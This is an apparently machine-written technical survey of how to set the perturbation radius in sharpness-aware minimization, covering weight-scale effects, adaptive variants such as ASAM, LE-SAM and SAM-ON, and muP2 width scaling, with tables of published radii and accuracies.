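Weight norms explain at most part of the remaining difference in tuned radii. After SAM training, the weight norm was 354 for ViT-B/16 and 390 for Mixer-B/16, so the tuned radii were 0.06% and 0.15% of the norm. Chen and colleagues suggest that Mixers need the largest radius because their loss landscapes are the sharpest. Without SAM, λmax was 180 for ResNet-152, 739 for ViT-B/16 and 1,644 for Mixer-B/16, but the Mixer also had smaller weights than the ViT. A crude correction, which treats the network as one scale-invariant layer, is to multiply λmax by the squared weight norm. This gives 54 million for the ViT and 64 million for the Mixer, a difference of about 20%, while the best radii differ threefold.

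When Chen and colleagues raised the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.5 for ViT-B/16 with SAM, the weight norm fell from 461 to 260 and λmax rose from 13.1 to 45.5. The product of λmax and the squared norm stayed between 2.4 and 3.1 million, so weight scale accounts for most of the rise in λmax. A perturbation radius of 0.2 went from 0.04% to 0.08% of the weight norm. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.7%.

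Normalization matters too, because the relative perturbation of scale-invariant layers drifts during training.

The radius also depends on the norm that defines the region. If each of 25 million weights can move by up to 0.00001, the corners of the resulting box are 0.05 from its center, as far as the surface of a ball of radius 0.05. For ASAM, ρ² is the sum of the squared relative changes of all the weights. At ρ = 1, the root-mean-square relative change is 0.02% in ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, and 71% in a network with two weights.

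The right radius also depends on the training recipe. For ViT-B/16, Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.2 in ordinary training, 0.1 in adversarial training, 0.05 with strong data augmentation and 0.02 in contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar representations to images of the same class. Weight scale is unlikely to explain the fourfold drop from ordinary training to strong augmentation. The recipe with strong augmentation had a lower learning rate and weight decay, but their ratio, which sets the equilibrium norm of scale-invariant weights under AdamW, was 0.01 in both recipes. More likely, augmentation already regularizes the network, so a smaller perturbation is enough.

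### Published radii

The table also includes settings from *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Rossi, Campelo and Oliveira, 2026). All the values are for ordinary supervised training.

| Network | Dataset | Optimizer | SAM | ASAM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven convolutional networks | CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.05 | 0.5 | Kwon and colleagues |
| The same seven | CIFAR-100 | SGD | 0.1 | 1.0 | Kwon and colleagues |
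| PyramidNet-272 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | SGD | 0.05 | 1.0 | Kwon and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | SGD | 0.05 | 1.0 | Kwon and colleagues |
| Transformer | German–English translation | Adam | 0.1 | 0.2 | Kwon and colleagues |
| Four convolutional networks | CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.1 | 0.05 | Rossi and colleagues |
| The same four | CIFAR-100 | SGD | 0.2 | 1.0 | Rossi and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | SGD | 0.04 | 0.5 | Rossi and colleagues |
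| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | ImageNet | SGD | 0.02 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-101, double-width ResNets | ImageNet | SGD | 0.05 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| ViT-S, patches of 32, 16, 14, 8 | ImageNet | AdamW | 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| ViT-B, patches of 32, 16 | ImageNet | AdamW | 0.15, 0.2 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Mixer-S, patches of 32, 16, 8 | ImageNet | AdamW | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | – | Chen and colleagues |
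| Mixer-B, patches of 32, 16, 8 | ImageNet | AdamW | 0.35, 0.6, 0.6 | – | Chen and colleagues |

Within the ViTs and Mixers, larger models and models with smaller patches (and so longer sequences) needed larger radii.

The three SAM radii for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were chosen with different group sizes for the perturbation. Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.02 and computed a separate perturbation for every 32 images, Rossi and colleagues used 0.04 with groups of 64, and Kwon and colleagues used 0.05 with groups of 128. The radius rises with group size, though this may be a coincidence because other settings differed too. Still, a published radius is hard to reuse without the group size.

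ASAM is scale-invariant, but its radius still needed a search. Kwon and colleagues searched radii from 0.00005 to 2 on CIFAR and from 0.005 to 2 for translation, and chose values from 0.2 to 1.0. Rossi and colleagues used 0.05 for ASAM on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the value Kwon and colleagues chose, and ASAM scored below SAM on all four networks.

### A fixed rise in loss

In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang and colleagues propose Loss-Equated SAM (LE-SAM), which keeps the rise in loss constant instead of the distance. Setting SAM's first-order rise in loss, ρ‖g‖, equal to a budget σ gives

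ρ = σ/‖g‖, so ε = σg/‖g‖²

This is the shortest perturbation that produces that first-order rise in the loss. Its radius grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so LE-SAM caps it at ρ_max and lowers σ to zero towards the end of training.

LE-SAM does better than SAM on the two-weight example with loss ½(w1w2 − 1)². Let r = w1w2 − 1 and n = √(w1² + w2²). The gradient has length |r|n, and a step of length ρ along it changes the product by about ρn. SAM fixes ρ, so the change grows with n. With LE-SAM, the change is about σ/|r|, which does not depend on how the product is split between the weights. At σ = 0.005, the LE-SAM step lowers the product by 0.049 when the weights start at (0.9, 1) and by 0.050 when they start at (9, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, the SAM step lowers it by 0.066 and 0.45, respectively.

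LE-SAM also corrects for the weight norm of a single scale-invariant layer. The layer's gradient is inversely proportional to its weight norm, so the radius grows in proportion to the norm and the perturbation turns the weights by the same angle at any scale.

With more than one product or layer, LE-SAM's rule fixes the total first-order rise in loss but not how much each product or layer contributes. If a network contains two separate products, each with weights (1, 1) and the same error, each accounts for half of the rise. After one pair is rescaled to (10, 0.1), that pair accounts for 98%. When the cap on the radius applies, LE-SAM is the same as SAM with radius ρ_max, so the dependence on scale returns in full. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR, with σ = 0.35 and a cap of 0.4, this happens whenever the gradient norm is below 0.875, until σ starts to fall.

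There is also a tension with convergence. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) analyzes perturbations of the form ρg/‖g‖^α for α between 0 and 1, where α = 1 is SAM. The proof guarantees that a full-batch step lowers the loss only while

‖g‖ > (Lρ)^(1/α)

Here L is an upper bound on the curvature. At L = 10 and ρ = 0.05, this floor is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.25 for α = ½, so a smaller α is better for convergence. In the two-weight example, however, the change in the product is proportional to n^(2−α), so only α = 2, which is LE-SAM, cancels the weight scale. For α = 2, the same inequality gives a floor of √(Lσ), which is 1.7 at L = 10 and σ = 0.3. LE-SAM therefore needs its shrinking budget to converge.

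To first order, LE-SAM still penalizes the gradient norm, but on a logarithmic scale. Both SAM and LE-SAM apply the gradient at w + ε, which is roughly g + Hε, where Hε is the derivative of ρ‖g‖ for SAM and of σ log‖g‖ for LE-SAM. The update therefore does not support Wang and colleagues' argument that a fixed budget turns the gradient-norm term in SAM's objective into a constant, leaving only curvature.

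The best practical argument for the rule is that nearly the same budget worked in several networks. Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.35 for ResNet-18 and 0.3 for a wide residual network and a PyramidNet on both CIFAR datasets, and 0.3 for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, LE-SAM beat SAM by 1.3 to 1.5 points. On ImageNet, it reached 77.4% with ResNet-50, against 76.7% for both SAM and ASAM. All of these networks are convolutional and were trained with SGD. The only transformer they tested was a pretrained ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR, so it is unknown whether σ = 0.3 would suit a Mixer.

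Weight decay may account for some of the gain. The paper reports a weight decay of 0.0005 for its CIFAR runs in general, but 0.001 for LE-SAM on ResNet-18 and the wide residual network.

### A radius that follows the gradient norm

Rossi and colleagues change the radius in the opposite direction. Their method, CAP-SAM, multiplies ρ by 1.001 if the gradient norm has risen or stayed the same since the previous step, and otherwise divides ρ by 1.001. They reason that escaping a sharp region requires a larger perturbation, while near a minimum the gradient is mostly batch noise and a large perturbation is uninformative.

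The rule uses only the direction of the change in the gradient norm, so a tenfold drop alters ρ by 0.1%, the same as a tiny drop. Doubling ρ takes 693 more increases than decreases.

In the two-weight example, CAP-SAM has the same problem as SAM. Rescaling multiplies successive gradients by about the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so the rule doesn't correct the starting radius. In a scale-invariant layer, the rule can make the problem worse, because growing weights shrink the gradient, which lowers ρ when the relative perturbation is already falling.

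Averaged over SAM and three of its variants, each on four networks, the changing radius added 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.14 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet and four altered versions of it, the average gain was 0.31. The CIFAR-100 figure depends heavily on ASAM, which gained 2.8 points on average, while the other three methods averaged 0.6. Some of ASAM's gain may come from a better starting value, since its fixed radius was 1 and its changing radius started at 0.2. On ImageNet, where both versions started from the same tuned radius, ordinary SAM gained 0.2 points on the standard test set.

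### A bound from linear stability

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, relate the radius to the learning rate η and the batch size b. They call a minimum linearly stable if the expected loss stays bounded when SAM starts close to it, and prove that every such minimum satisfies

λmax ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

where Γ is an upper bound on the average gradient norm. The proof assumes squared error, a network that fits its data exactly, and a model that is linear in its weights near the minimum.

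The cube root comes from the batch noise in SAM's gradient. With G the average outer product of the output gradients, which equals the Hessian H at such a minimum, the noise covariance contains the term 4ρL(w)GH/(b‖g‖). One update with this noise adds about

2ρη² L(w) Tr(H³)/(b‖g‖)

to the expected loss. The loss can stay bounded only if the factor multiplying L(w) is at most 1, and Tr(H³) is at least λmax³.

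Keeping the bound fixed requires ρ to be proportional to b/η², so halving the learning rate would require four times the radius, and doubling the batch size would require twice the radius. Changing ρ alone has a weak effect, because halving the limit on λmax requires eight times the radius. At b = 128, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and Γ = 1, the bound is 40, which is looser than the limit of 2/η = 20 for plain gradient descent. It becomes tighter only when the gradient norm is below 0.125.

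Deng and Pang tested the relationship between radius and λmax on 900 networks, combining ResNet-18 and VGG-19 with five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii on CIFAR-100. The rank correlation was negative in all 50 combinations of network, batch size and learning rate, ranging from −0.68 to −0.99 for ResNet-18 and from −0.30 to −0.99 for VGG-19. Mason-Williams and colleagues mostly found sharper minima at the larger radii they tried, but they used scale-corrected measures, which also depend on the network's confidence.

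The accuracy results do not favour flatter minima. Across all settings, test accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with (b/(2ρη²))^(1/3), which is large when the bound allows sharp minima. Accuracy therefore tended to be higher with smaller radii, smaller learning rates or larger batches. The grid included extreme settings, such as learning rates up to 0.2 with batches of 32, which may have raised the correlation. Either way, the bound does not show which radius gives the best accuracy.

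The bound also depends on weight scale. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies λmax by 50. At equal error, the same move multiplies the gradient norm by about 7, which raises the right-hand side of the bound by a factor of only 1.9. The bound can therefore exclude one of two weight settings that compute the same function.

Deng and Pang's own method, TLC-SAM, does not compute ρ from the bound. It tries to keep the radius as large as SAM's linear approximation allows, using the relative error

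E = |actual rise in loss − ρ‖g‖| / (ρ‖g‖)

The method compares a running average of E with its value at the previous adjustment, then raises ρ if the error has fallen and lowers it if the error has grown. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the radius started at 0.1 and often reached 0.3 after epoch 145. Accuracy was 81.61%, compared with 81.08% for SAM. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the gain over SAM ranged from −0.01 to 0.53 points.

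The error E depends on weight scale. At ρ = 0.05, it is 0.31 at (0.9, 1) and 2.25 at (9, 0.1). TLC-SAM does not adjust for this difference because it responds only to changes in E. A rule with a target of E = 0.31 everywhere would use a radius of 0.0068 at (9, 0.1). The table compares the options by how far one uphill step lowers the product w1w2 from 0.9.

| Rule | From (0.9, 1) | From (9, 0.1) |
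|---|---|---|
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.45 |
| CAP-SAM or TLC-SAM, starting at 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.45 |
| LE-SAM without the cap, σ = 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Radius chosen so that E = 0.31 | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| ASAM without its stabilizing constant, ρ = 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

These rules cannot be ranked from the accuracy results. LE-SAM shrinks the radius when the gradient norm rises and CAP-SAM enlarges it, yet published results show gains over SAM for both on the same benchmarks. The SAM baseline for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 is 80.17% in Wang and colleagues' paper, 80.52% in Rossi and colleagues' and 81.08% in Deng and Pang's, a spread larger than most of the reported gains.

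### Setting the radius in practice

Four quantities are worth logging, and SAM's two gradient computations already supply almost everything needed for them:

- the relative perturbation of each layer b, which is ρ‖g_b‖/(‖g‖‖w_b‖)
- the gradient norm ‖g‖ and the predicted rise in loss, ρ‖g‖
- the actual rise, L(w + ε) − L(w), on the same batch
- the relative error E between the two rises

Choosing ρ so that E or the predicted rise matches its value in a network where SAM worked well is a more sensible starting point for a new network than copying ρ. This follows from the two-weight example, but nobody has tested it as a tuning method. For ASAM, Deng and Pang give the equivalent length along the gradient as ρ‖T_w g‖/‖g‖. ASAM at 0.5 therefore matches SAM at 0.05 when the weights that receive the largest gradients are about 0.1 in size.

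The search should cover a wide range on a logarithmic scale. Six values, doubling from 0.02 to 0.64, span all the tuned SAM radii in the table. For a convolutional network trained with SGD, the four values from 0.02 to 0.16 are usually enough. Steps of a factor of two are fairly safe, though the accuracy lost by missing the best radius varies. Halving the best radius lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 1.1 points. When Huang and colleagues tested their own SAM variant, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 81.2% and 81.8% for radii from 0.1 to 0.3. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, the search should continue beyond it. A new search is needed after a change in augmentation, weight decay, learning rate or width.

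Wang and colleagues found that switching from SGD to SAM at epoch 160 of 200 gave almost the same accuracy as using SAM throughout. Six runs with different radii could therefore share the first 160 epochs and differ only in the last 40, using about a quarter of the computation of six full SAM runs. The best radius for the last 40 epochs may not be the best for a full run, so the chosen radius needs one full run as a check.

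An adaptive form is most useful when the logged relative perturbations differ by a factor of ten or more between layers, or drift strongly during training. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses ASAM's normalization to reduce the dependence on weight scale. ASAM still needs its own radius search, and published values suggest a range of 0.1 to 2. For a convolutional network trained with SGD, LE-SAM with σ near 0.3 is a reasonable alternative if tuning time is short. If all layers have similar relative perturbations and the training recipe is fixed, SAM with a well-tuned radius will probably do about as well as ASAM or LE-SAM.

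## How the right radius changes with network width and layer type

Searching for a new radius at every width takes a lot of compute, because the widest networks take longest to train. Tuning ρ on a narrow network and calculating the value for a wide one would take less. Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *µP2*, worked out how SAM behaves as networks get wider and found that no single radius for the whole network, however it changes with width, keeps SAM's perturbation meaningful in every layer.

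### Maximal update parametrization

The width n of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, or of channels in a convolutional network. With the usual initialization and the same learning rate for every layer, the activations in very wide hidden layers barely change during training. Maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, corrects this by making each layer's initial weights and learning rate depend on n. The best learning rate then stays about the same across widths, so tuning it once on a small network is enough.

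The table gives the rules for a fully connected network trained with SGD. The last three rows show only how each quantity depends on n, leaving out constants.

| | Input layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the initial weights | 1/(number of inputs) | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate | ηn | η | η/n |
| Length of the layer's gradient | 1/√n | 1 | √n |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | √n | √n | 1/√n |
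| Spectral norm of the weights | √n | 1 | 1/√n |

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input vector. For a random hidden-layer matrix whose entries have variance 1/n, where n is the width, the Frobenius norm grows from 16 at width 256 to 64 at width 4,096, while the spectral norm stays about 2.

### One radius for the whole network

In a wide μP network, the output layer has by far the largest gradient norm, so it gets nearly all of the radius that SAM divides among the layers.

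Suppose the network has one output, the dot product of the output weights and a vector x of n activations. The gradient with respect to these weights is proportional to x, so a step of length ρ along it changes the output by ρ‖x‖. If the activations have a typical size of 1, this change is ρ√n. With ρ = 0.05, the output changes by 0.8 at width 256 and by 3.2 at width 4,096.

If the radius scales with width n as ρn^(−d), the change in the output scales as ρn^(½−d). When d is below ½, as in ordinary SAM (d = 0), this change grows without limit as the network gets wider, and training becomes unstable. When d is above ½, the perturbation fades away in every layer, and SAM turns into plain SGD. When d = ½, the change in the output stays constant, but only the output layer is still meaningfully perturbed.

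Haas and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks, assuming that the batch size and the number of training steps stay fixed while the width grows. The result holds for standard initialization as well as for μP.

The effect of a perturbation on a hidden layer depends on how much it changes the layer's output relative to the output the weights produce. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, one of them the incoming activations. The perturbation is therefore aligned with those activations and stretches them by its full spectral norm. Haas and colleagues call a perturbation effective if its spectral norm stays in proportion to that of the layer's weights as the width n grows. In μP, the spectral norm of the weights is proportional to √(outputs/inputs), where outputs and inputs are the layer's output and input dimensions.

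The table shows how this ratio changes when the width rises from 256 to 4,096, a factor of 16. The values follow from the gradient lengths and spectral norms above.

| Layer | Fixed radius (d = 0) | d = ½ | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 64 times smaller | 256 times smaller | 1,024 times smaller |
| Hidden | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 64 times smaller |
| Output | 4 times larger | Unchanged | 4 times smaller |

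Comparing relative perturbations across widths requires the spectral norm of the weights. The Frobenius norm of the hidden weights grows as the square root of the width, so an equally effective perturbation would look four times smaller relative to that norm at width 4,096 than at width 256.

The instability appears at ordinary widths. Haas and colleagues trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 in μP, trying radii spaced by a factor of 1.8. The largest radius at which training still worked was 0.18 at width 64, 0.10 at width 256, 0.056 at width 1,024 and 0.018 at width 4,096. A decline proportional to 1/√n from the width-64 value would give 0.09, 0.044 and 0.022 at the three larger widths.

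With d = ½, the range of workable radii no longer depended on width. But SAM then behaved almost exactly like a version that perturbs only the output layer, and did not consistently beat SGD. A very wide network trained with a single radius could therefore skip most of SAM's first gradient computation, because the perturbation needs only the output layer's gradient.

Haas and colleagues tested whether perturbing only the first layer effectively is enough for SAM to work, since that also changes the activations in all later layers. The activations and weight updates in all layers changed by about as much as when every layer had its own effective perturbation, but SAM no longer improved test accuracy or reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

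### The μP² multipliers

Maximal update and perturbation parametrization (μP²) keeps μP's rules for initialization and learning rates and adds one multiplier per layer type, a power of the width n, to SAM's perturbation. It multiplies each layer's gradient by that layer's multiplier, divides the vector of all the scaled gradients by its length, and multiplies the result by ρ√n.

| Quantity | Multiplier | At width 256 | At width 4,096 | Change |
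|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the whole perturbation | n^(1/2) | 16 | 64 | 4 times larger |
| Gradient of the input layer | n^(1/2) | 16 | 64 | 4 times larger |
| Gradients of the hidden layers | n^(−1/2) | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 times smaller |
| Gradient of the output layer | n^(−3/2) | 1/4,096 | 1/262,144 | 64 times smaller |

After the multiplication, the gradients of the input, hidden and output layers have lengths proportional to 1, 1/√n and 1/n, so the input layer now dominates the total. The final perturbations have lengths proportional to ρ√n, ρ and ρ/√n, the same dependence on n as the spectral norms of the weights. With ρ fixed, increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 makes the input layer's perturbation four times longer, leaves the hidden layers' unchanged, and makes the output layer's four times shorter.

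Compared with ordinary SAM at a fixed radius, this makes the perturbation 64 times larger in the input layer, four times larger in the hidden layers and four times smaller in the output layer. These factors exactly cancel those in the first column of the previous table.

Haas and colleagues proved that μP² is the only stable choice of multipliers that perturbs every layer effectively. Scaling all three gradients by the same factor makes no difference, because the normalization cancels it. They also proved that no such choice exists with standard initialization, because its output weights, with variance 1/n, are too large. Layerwise radii alone therefore cannot make SAM both stable and effective in every layer of a wide network with standard initialization.

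Ordinary SAM with one fixed radius can also perturb all layers effectively if the network multiplies its input weights by √n and its output weights by 1/√n in every forward pass. However, these factors conflict with methods for training in low numerical precision.

Haas and colleagues' code for vision transformers uses a base width at which μP² and the standard parametrization coincide, so settings known to work at that width carry over. At 16 times the base width, the code multiplies the radius of the input and output weights, biases and normalization parameters by 16, and their contribution to the gradient norm by 4. Hidden matrices keep their original settings. These factors differ from those in the table because the network here also divides its output by n.

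The multipliers in μP² depend only on the width, so two networks of equal width that differ by a function-preserving rescaling still receive different perturbations. μP² therefore does not remove the problem that ASAM addresses.

### Which layers each method reaches

ASAM and SAM-ON both change how the perturbation is divided between layers. ASAM scales each weight's perturbation by that weight's size, while SAM-ON perturbs only the learned scales and shifts of the normalization layers. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) proposed SAM-ON in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*. They also tested a layerwise form of ASAM, which scales the perturbation by the norm of the whole layer.

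Haas and colleagues worked out which layers each method perturbs effectively in a wide μP network when all layers share one radius.

| Method | Input layer, biases, normalization | Hidden layers | Output layer | How the shared radius must grow in μP² | Extra layerwise multipliers in μP² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | No | No | Yes | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) for input, n^(−1/2) for hidden, n^(−3/2) for output |
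| Layerwise ASAM | No | Yes | No | Constant | 1/n for hidden layers |
| Elementwise ASAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | n^(1/2) | None |
| SAM-ON | Yes (normalization only) | Not perturbed | Not perturbed | n^(1/2) | None |

Elementwise ASAM needs no layerwise correction. In μP, a typical weight has size 1 in the input layer, 1/√n in the hidden layers and 1/n in the output layer. The corresponding gradient entries are about 1/n, 1/n and 1. ASAM multiplies the gradient by the squared weight, which gives 1/n, 1/n² and 1/n². An effective perturbation needs entries of 1, 1/n and 1/n, which are n times larger in every layer, so one radius can correct all of them.

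Although ASAM cancels weight rescaling, its radius must still grow as √n, where n is the network width. A radius of 0.5 at width 256 therefore corresponds to 2 at width 4,096. This is one reason why published ASAM radii vary so much.

These results for ASAM are less secure than those for SAM. The mathematical framework cannot represent either form of ASAM, so Haas and colleagues derived the rules by assuming that its perturbations align with activations as SAM's do. The elementwise rule worked in their experiments, but the best radius for layerwise ASAM still appeared to grow with width after the correction, which suggests the assumption does not quite hold there.

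### Does the radius transfer?

The clearest test used the three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, each trained for 20 epochs. With μP², the best combination of learning rate and radius was stable at widths of 1,024 and above. The best radii in the search were between 0.1 and 0.32 at widths 256, 1,024 and 4,096. SAM improved test accuracy over SGD from about 52% to 54% at width 256, from 55% to 57% at 1,024, and from 58% to 59% at 4,096. These networks overfit badly, and Haas and colleagues reported the best test accuracy during training, so the absolute accuracies are optimistic.

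The ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 varied the number of channels from half to four times the standard number. The settings were tuned at half width, using at least 150 runs for each method, and the learning rates and radii were refined later. The table gives test accuracy in percent at four times the standard width.

| Parametrization | SAM, one radius | SAM, μP² radii | SAM-ON | Elementwise ASAM |
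|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.00 | – | 97.29 | 97.15 |
| μP | 97.19 | 97.23 | 97.34 | 97.32 |

In μP, layerwise radii improved SAM by only 0.04 points, less than the standard deviation between runs (0.05 and 0.08). SGD reached about 96.3%, so a single tuned radius gave most of the benefit of SAM. As the network got wider, the best radius moved towards the edge of instability when a single radius was scaled by 1/√n, but stayed in place with μP².

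The main argument for μP² is therefore that it reduces the compute needed for tuning. Haas and colleagues expect greater accuracy gains in models too big to tune, but they did not test this.

The most practical evidence comes from a six-layer vision transformer (ViT-S/16) trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The best radius was about the same at widths 192, 384 and 768, and SAM clearly outperformed AdamW at each width. One epoch on a single GPU took 2,550 seconds at width 192 and 9,802 seconds at width 768, so trying six radii would take about 18 days of GPU time at width 192 and 68 days at width 768.

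Networks in the standard parametrization sometimes transfer their settings too, which limits how far one can rely on the theory. After long training on CIFAR-10, some standard fully connected networks kept the same best learning rate and radius across widths without any correction. So did standard ResNets once momentum, weight decay and label smoothing were well chosen. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that this strongly contradicts the infinite-width theory, and they do not know whether limited width or long training is the cause. They expect the best learning rate to shrink with width in standard language models.

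The best radius also grew with width in Chen and colleagues' vision transformers, which used the standard parametrization. It doubled from ViT-S/16 to ViT-B/16, which is twice as wide. The theory implies that the largest stable radius eventually falls as width grows, so either these networks are far from the infinite-width limit or other differences between the models matter more.

Tuning on a small network can also mislead. In one μP experiment with a single scaled radius, one choice of input and output multipliers worked best at widths up to 256, but another worked better in wider networks. The theory does not cover depth, so it remains unclear how SAM's perturbation should change when a network gains layers. A model that grows in both width and depth would still need a check at full size.

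### Perturbing only the normalization layers

The scales and shifts in normalization layers typically make up about 0.1% of a network's weights. Müller and colleagues found that perturbing only these often works better than perturbing all the weights. The second gradient and the update still cover the whole network.

A wide residual network (WRN-28-10) reached 80.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with SGD, 83.1% with SAM and 84.2% with SAM-ON. Vision transformers trained from scratch gained more when SAM-ON replaced SAM. The small ViT-T rose from 64.7% to 69.8% on CIFAR-100, although both figures are low for that dataset.

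Perturbing all weights sometimes works as well as or better than perturbing only the normalization layers (SAM-ON). With stronger augmentation on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 reached 76.3% accuracy with SAM and 76.0% with SAM-ON. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 did best with layerwise ASAM on all weights, at 78.1%, compared with 77.9% when it perturbed only the normalization layers. For a ViT-S/32 trained on ImageNet with AdamW, the two approaches were about equal.

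Perturbing few weights does not by itself explain the improvement. When Müller and colleagues perturbed a random 0.05% of the WRN-28-10's weights, the same share that SAM-ON perturbs, accuracy was only 81.0%. Choosing the same number of weights by their estimated Fisher information gave 83.1%, no better than SAM on all weights.

Haas and colleagues' analysis offers a partial explanation. Normalization parameters scale like input weights, which ordinary SAM barely perturbs in a wide network. Elementwise ASAM does perturb them, which fits the experiments. When Müller and colleagues left the normalization layers out of the perturbation, elementwise ASAM with the usual ellipsoid lost much of its accuracy, while SAM did about as well as before. But SAM-ON also does well in networks of ordinary width, and nobody has explained why these parameters matter so much.

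The SAM-ON results also weaken the idea that SAM works by finding flat minima. Müller and colleagues measured worst-case adaptive sharpness with normalized logits in the WRN-28-10. At a radius of 0.005, it was 0.20 after SGD, 0.14 after SAM and 0.30 after SAM-ON, which was the most accurate of the three. Because they normalized the logits, differences in overall confidence cannot explain the ranking. A few other sharpness measures gave a different order. Müller and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for perturbations that are invariant to more rescalings.

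SAM-ON saves some time, though less than you might expect from the tiny share of weights it perturbs, because the gradient for the first normalization layers still has to pass through the whole network. Perturbing only the normalization layers in the last block cut SAM's extra computing time by more than half, with little loss of accuracy.

### Perturbations measured in spectral norm

If the spectral norm determines whether a perturbation is effective, SAM could use it directly to define the region it searches. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) do this in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*. For each weight matrix, they replace all the nonzero singular values of the gradient, the factors by which the gradient matrix stretches different directions, with 1. Multiplying the result by ρ gives the perturbation of spectral norm ρ that most increases the loss, to first order. Every matrix gets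 the full radius, whatever its share of the gradient. Biases and normalization parameters get an ordinary perturbation with its own scaling factor.

Muon, an optimizer that many developers of large language models use, applies the same operation to its weight updates. Zhong and colleagues combined three kinds of perturbation with Muon and with a conventional optimizer (AdamW for the vision transformer, SGD with separate weight decay for the ResNet). The table gives ImageNet validation accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

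| Perturbation | ViT-S/16, AdamW | ViT-S/16, Muon | ResNet-50, SGD | ResNet-50, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26 | 74.95 | 77.35 | 77.05 |
| Ordinary SAM | 79.17 | 79.97 | 77.99 | 77.84 |
| Spectral norm | 78.71 | 80.23 | 77.77 | 78.55 |

The spectral perturbation beat ordinary SAM only when Muon also made the updates. That combination gave the best accuracy for both networks, but it beat ordinary SAM with Muon by just 0.26 points for the transformer and 0.71 for the ResNet. With the conventional optimizers, the spectral perturbation was slightly worse than ordinary SAM. Zhong and colleagues do not know why it works better with Muon. Both methods ran for the same number of epochs, although the spectral version needs some extra computation at each step.

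Radii for spectral and Euclidean perturbations are not interchangeable. A perturbation of an n × n matrix with spectral norm ρ can stretch up to n directions by ρ at once, so its Euclidean length can reach ρ√n, or about 20ρ when n = 384. This may be why smaller values of ρ worked better for the spectral versions in a radius search on CIFAR-100.

For square hidden matrices, a fixed spectral radius satisfies the condition for an effective perturbation at any width, because their spectral norm does not grow with width. Input and output matrices would still need the factor √(outputs/inputs). Zhong and colleagues did not test whether their radius transfers between widths. Haas and colleagues tried a related rule that normalizes each layer's gradient separately and applies this factor. It did somewhat worse than SAM's joint normalization, particularly in ResNets.

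Spectral perturbations reduce the dependence on weight scale but do not remove it. If one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve, the ratio between their relative perturbations changes by a factor of 4, compared with 16 for ordinary SAM. To cancel the rescaling, the radius would have to be proportional to each matrix's current norm.

### Block-wise radii

GEAR-SAM, by Huang and colleagues, divides SAM's radius among large blocks of the network using a running average of squared gradient norms. In a ResNet-18, the blocks are the first layer, four groups of residual layers and the classifier. Over the first 40 epochs on CIFAR-100, GEAR-SAM cut the classifier's share of the radius faster than SAM did and gave more to the last two residual groups.

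Huang and colleagues report that GEAR-SAM reached test accuracies on CIFAR-100 of 81.7% for ResNet-18, 85.5% for a wide residual network and 86.9% for a PyramidNet, which are 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than with SAM. On CIFAR-10 the gains were at most 0.16 points. After training on CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18's λmax on the test set was 366 with SGD, 201 with SAM and 193 with GEAR-SAM.

The largest gains are the hardest to interpret. With wrong labels on 60% of the CIFAR-100 training images, accuracy rose from 35.6% with SAM to 50.5% with Huang and colleagues' method. But on CIFAR-10, SAM scored higher with 80% wrong labels than with 60% (76.9% against 67.2%), so the baseline looks unreliable. In fine-tuning an EfficientNet-B0 on a flower dataset, their method beat SAM by 6 points, but they used a radius of 0.2 for their method and 0.05 for SAM, so some or all of that gain could come from the radius.

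This rule would make the imbalance worse in a very wide μP network. The output layer's gradient is √n times as long as a hidden layer's, and squaring the norms raises the ratio between their radii to n. The classifier's falling share in the ResNet-18 shows that the wide-network limit does not describe a network of ordinary width after the first epochs. Still, a block-wise rule that works at one width may need a correction to work at another.
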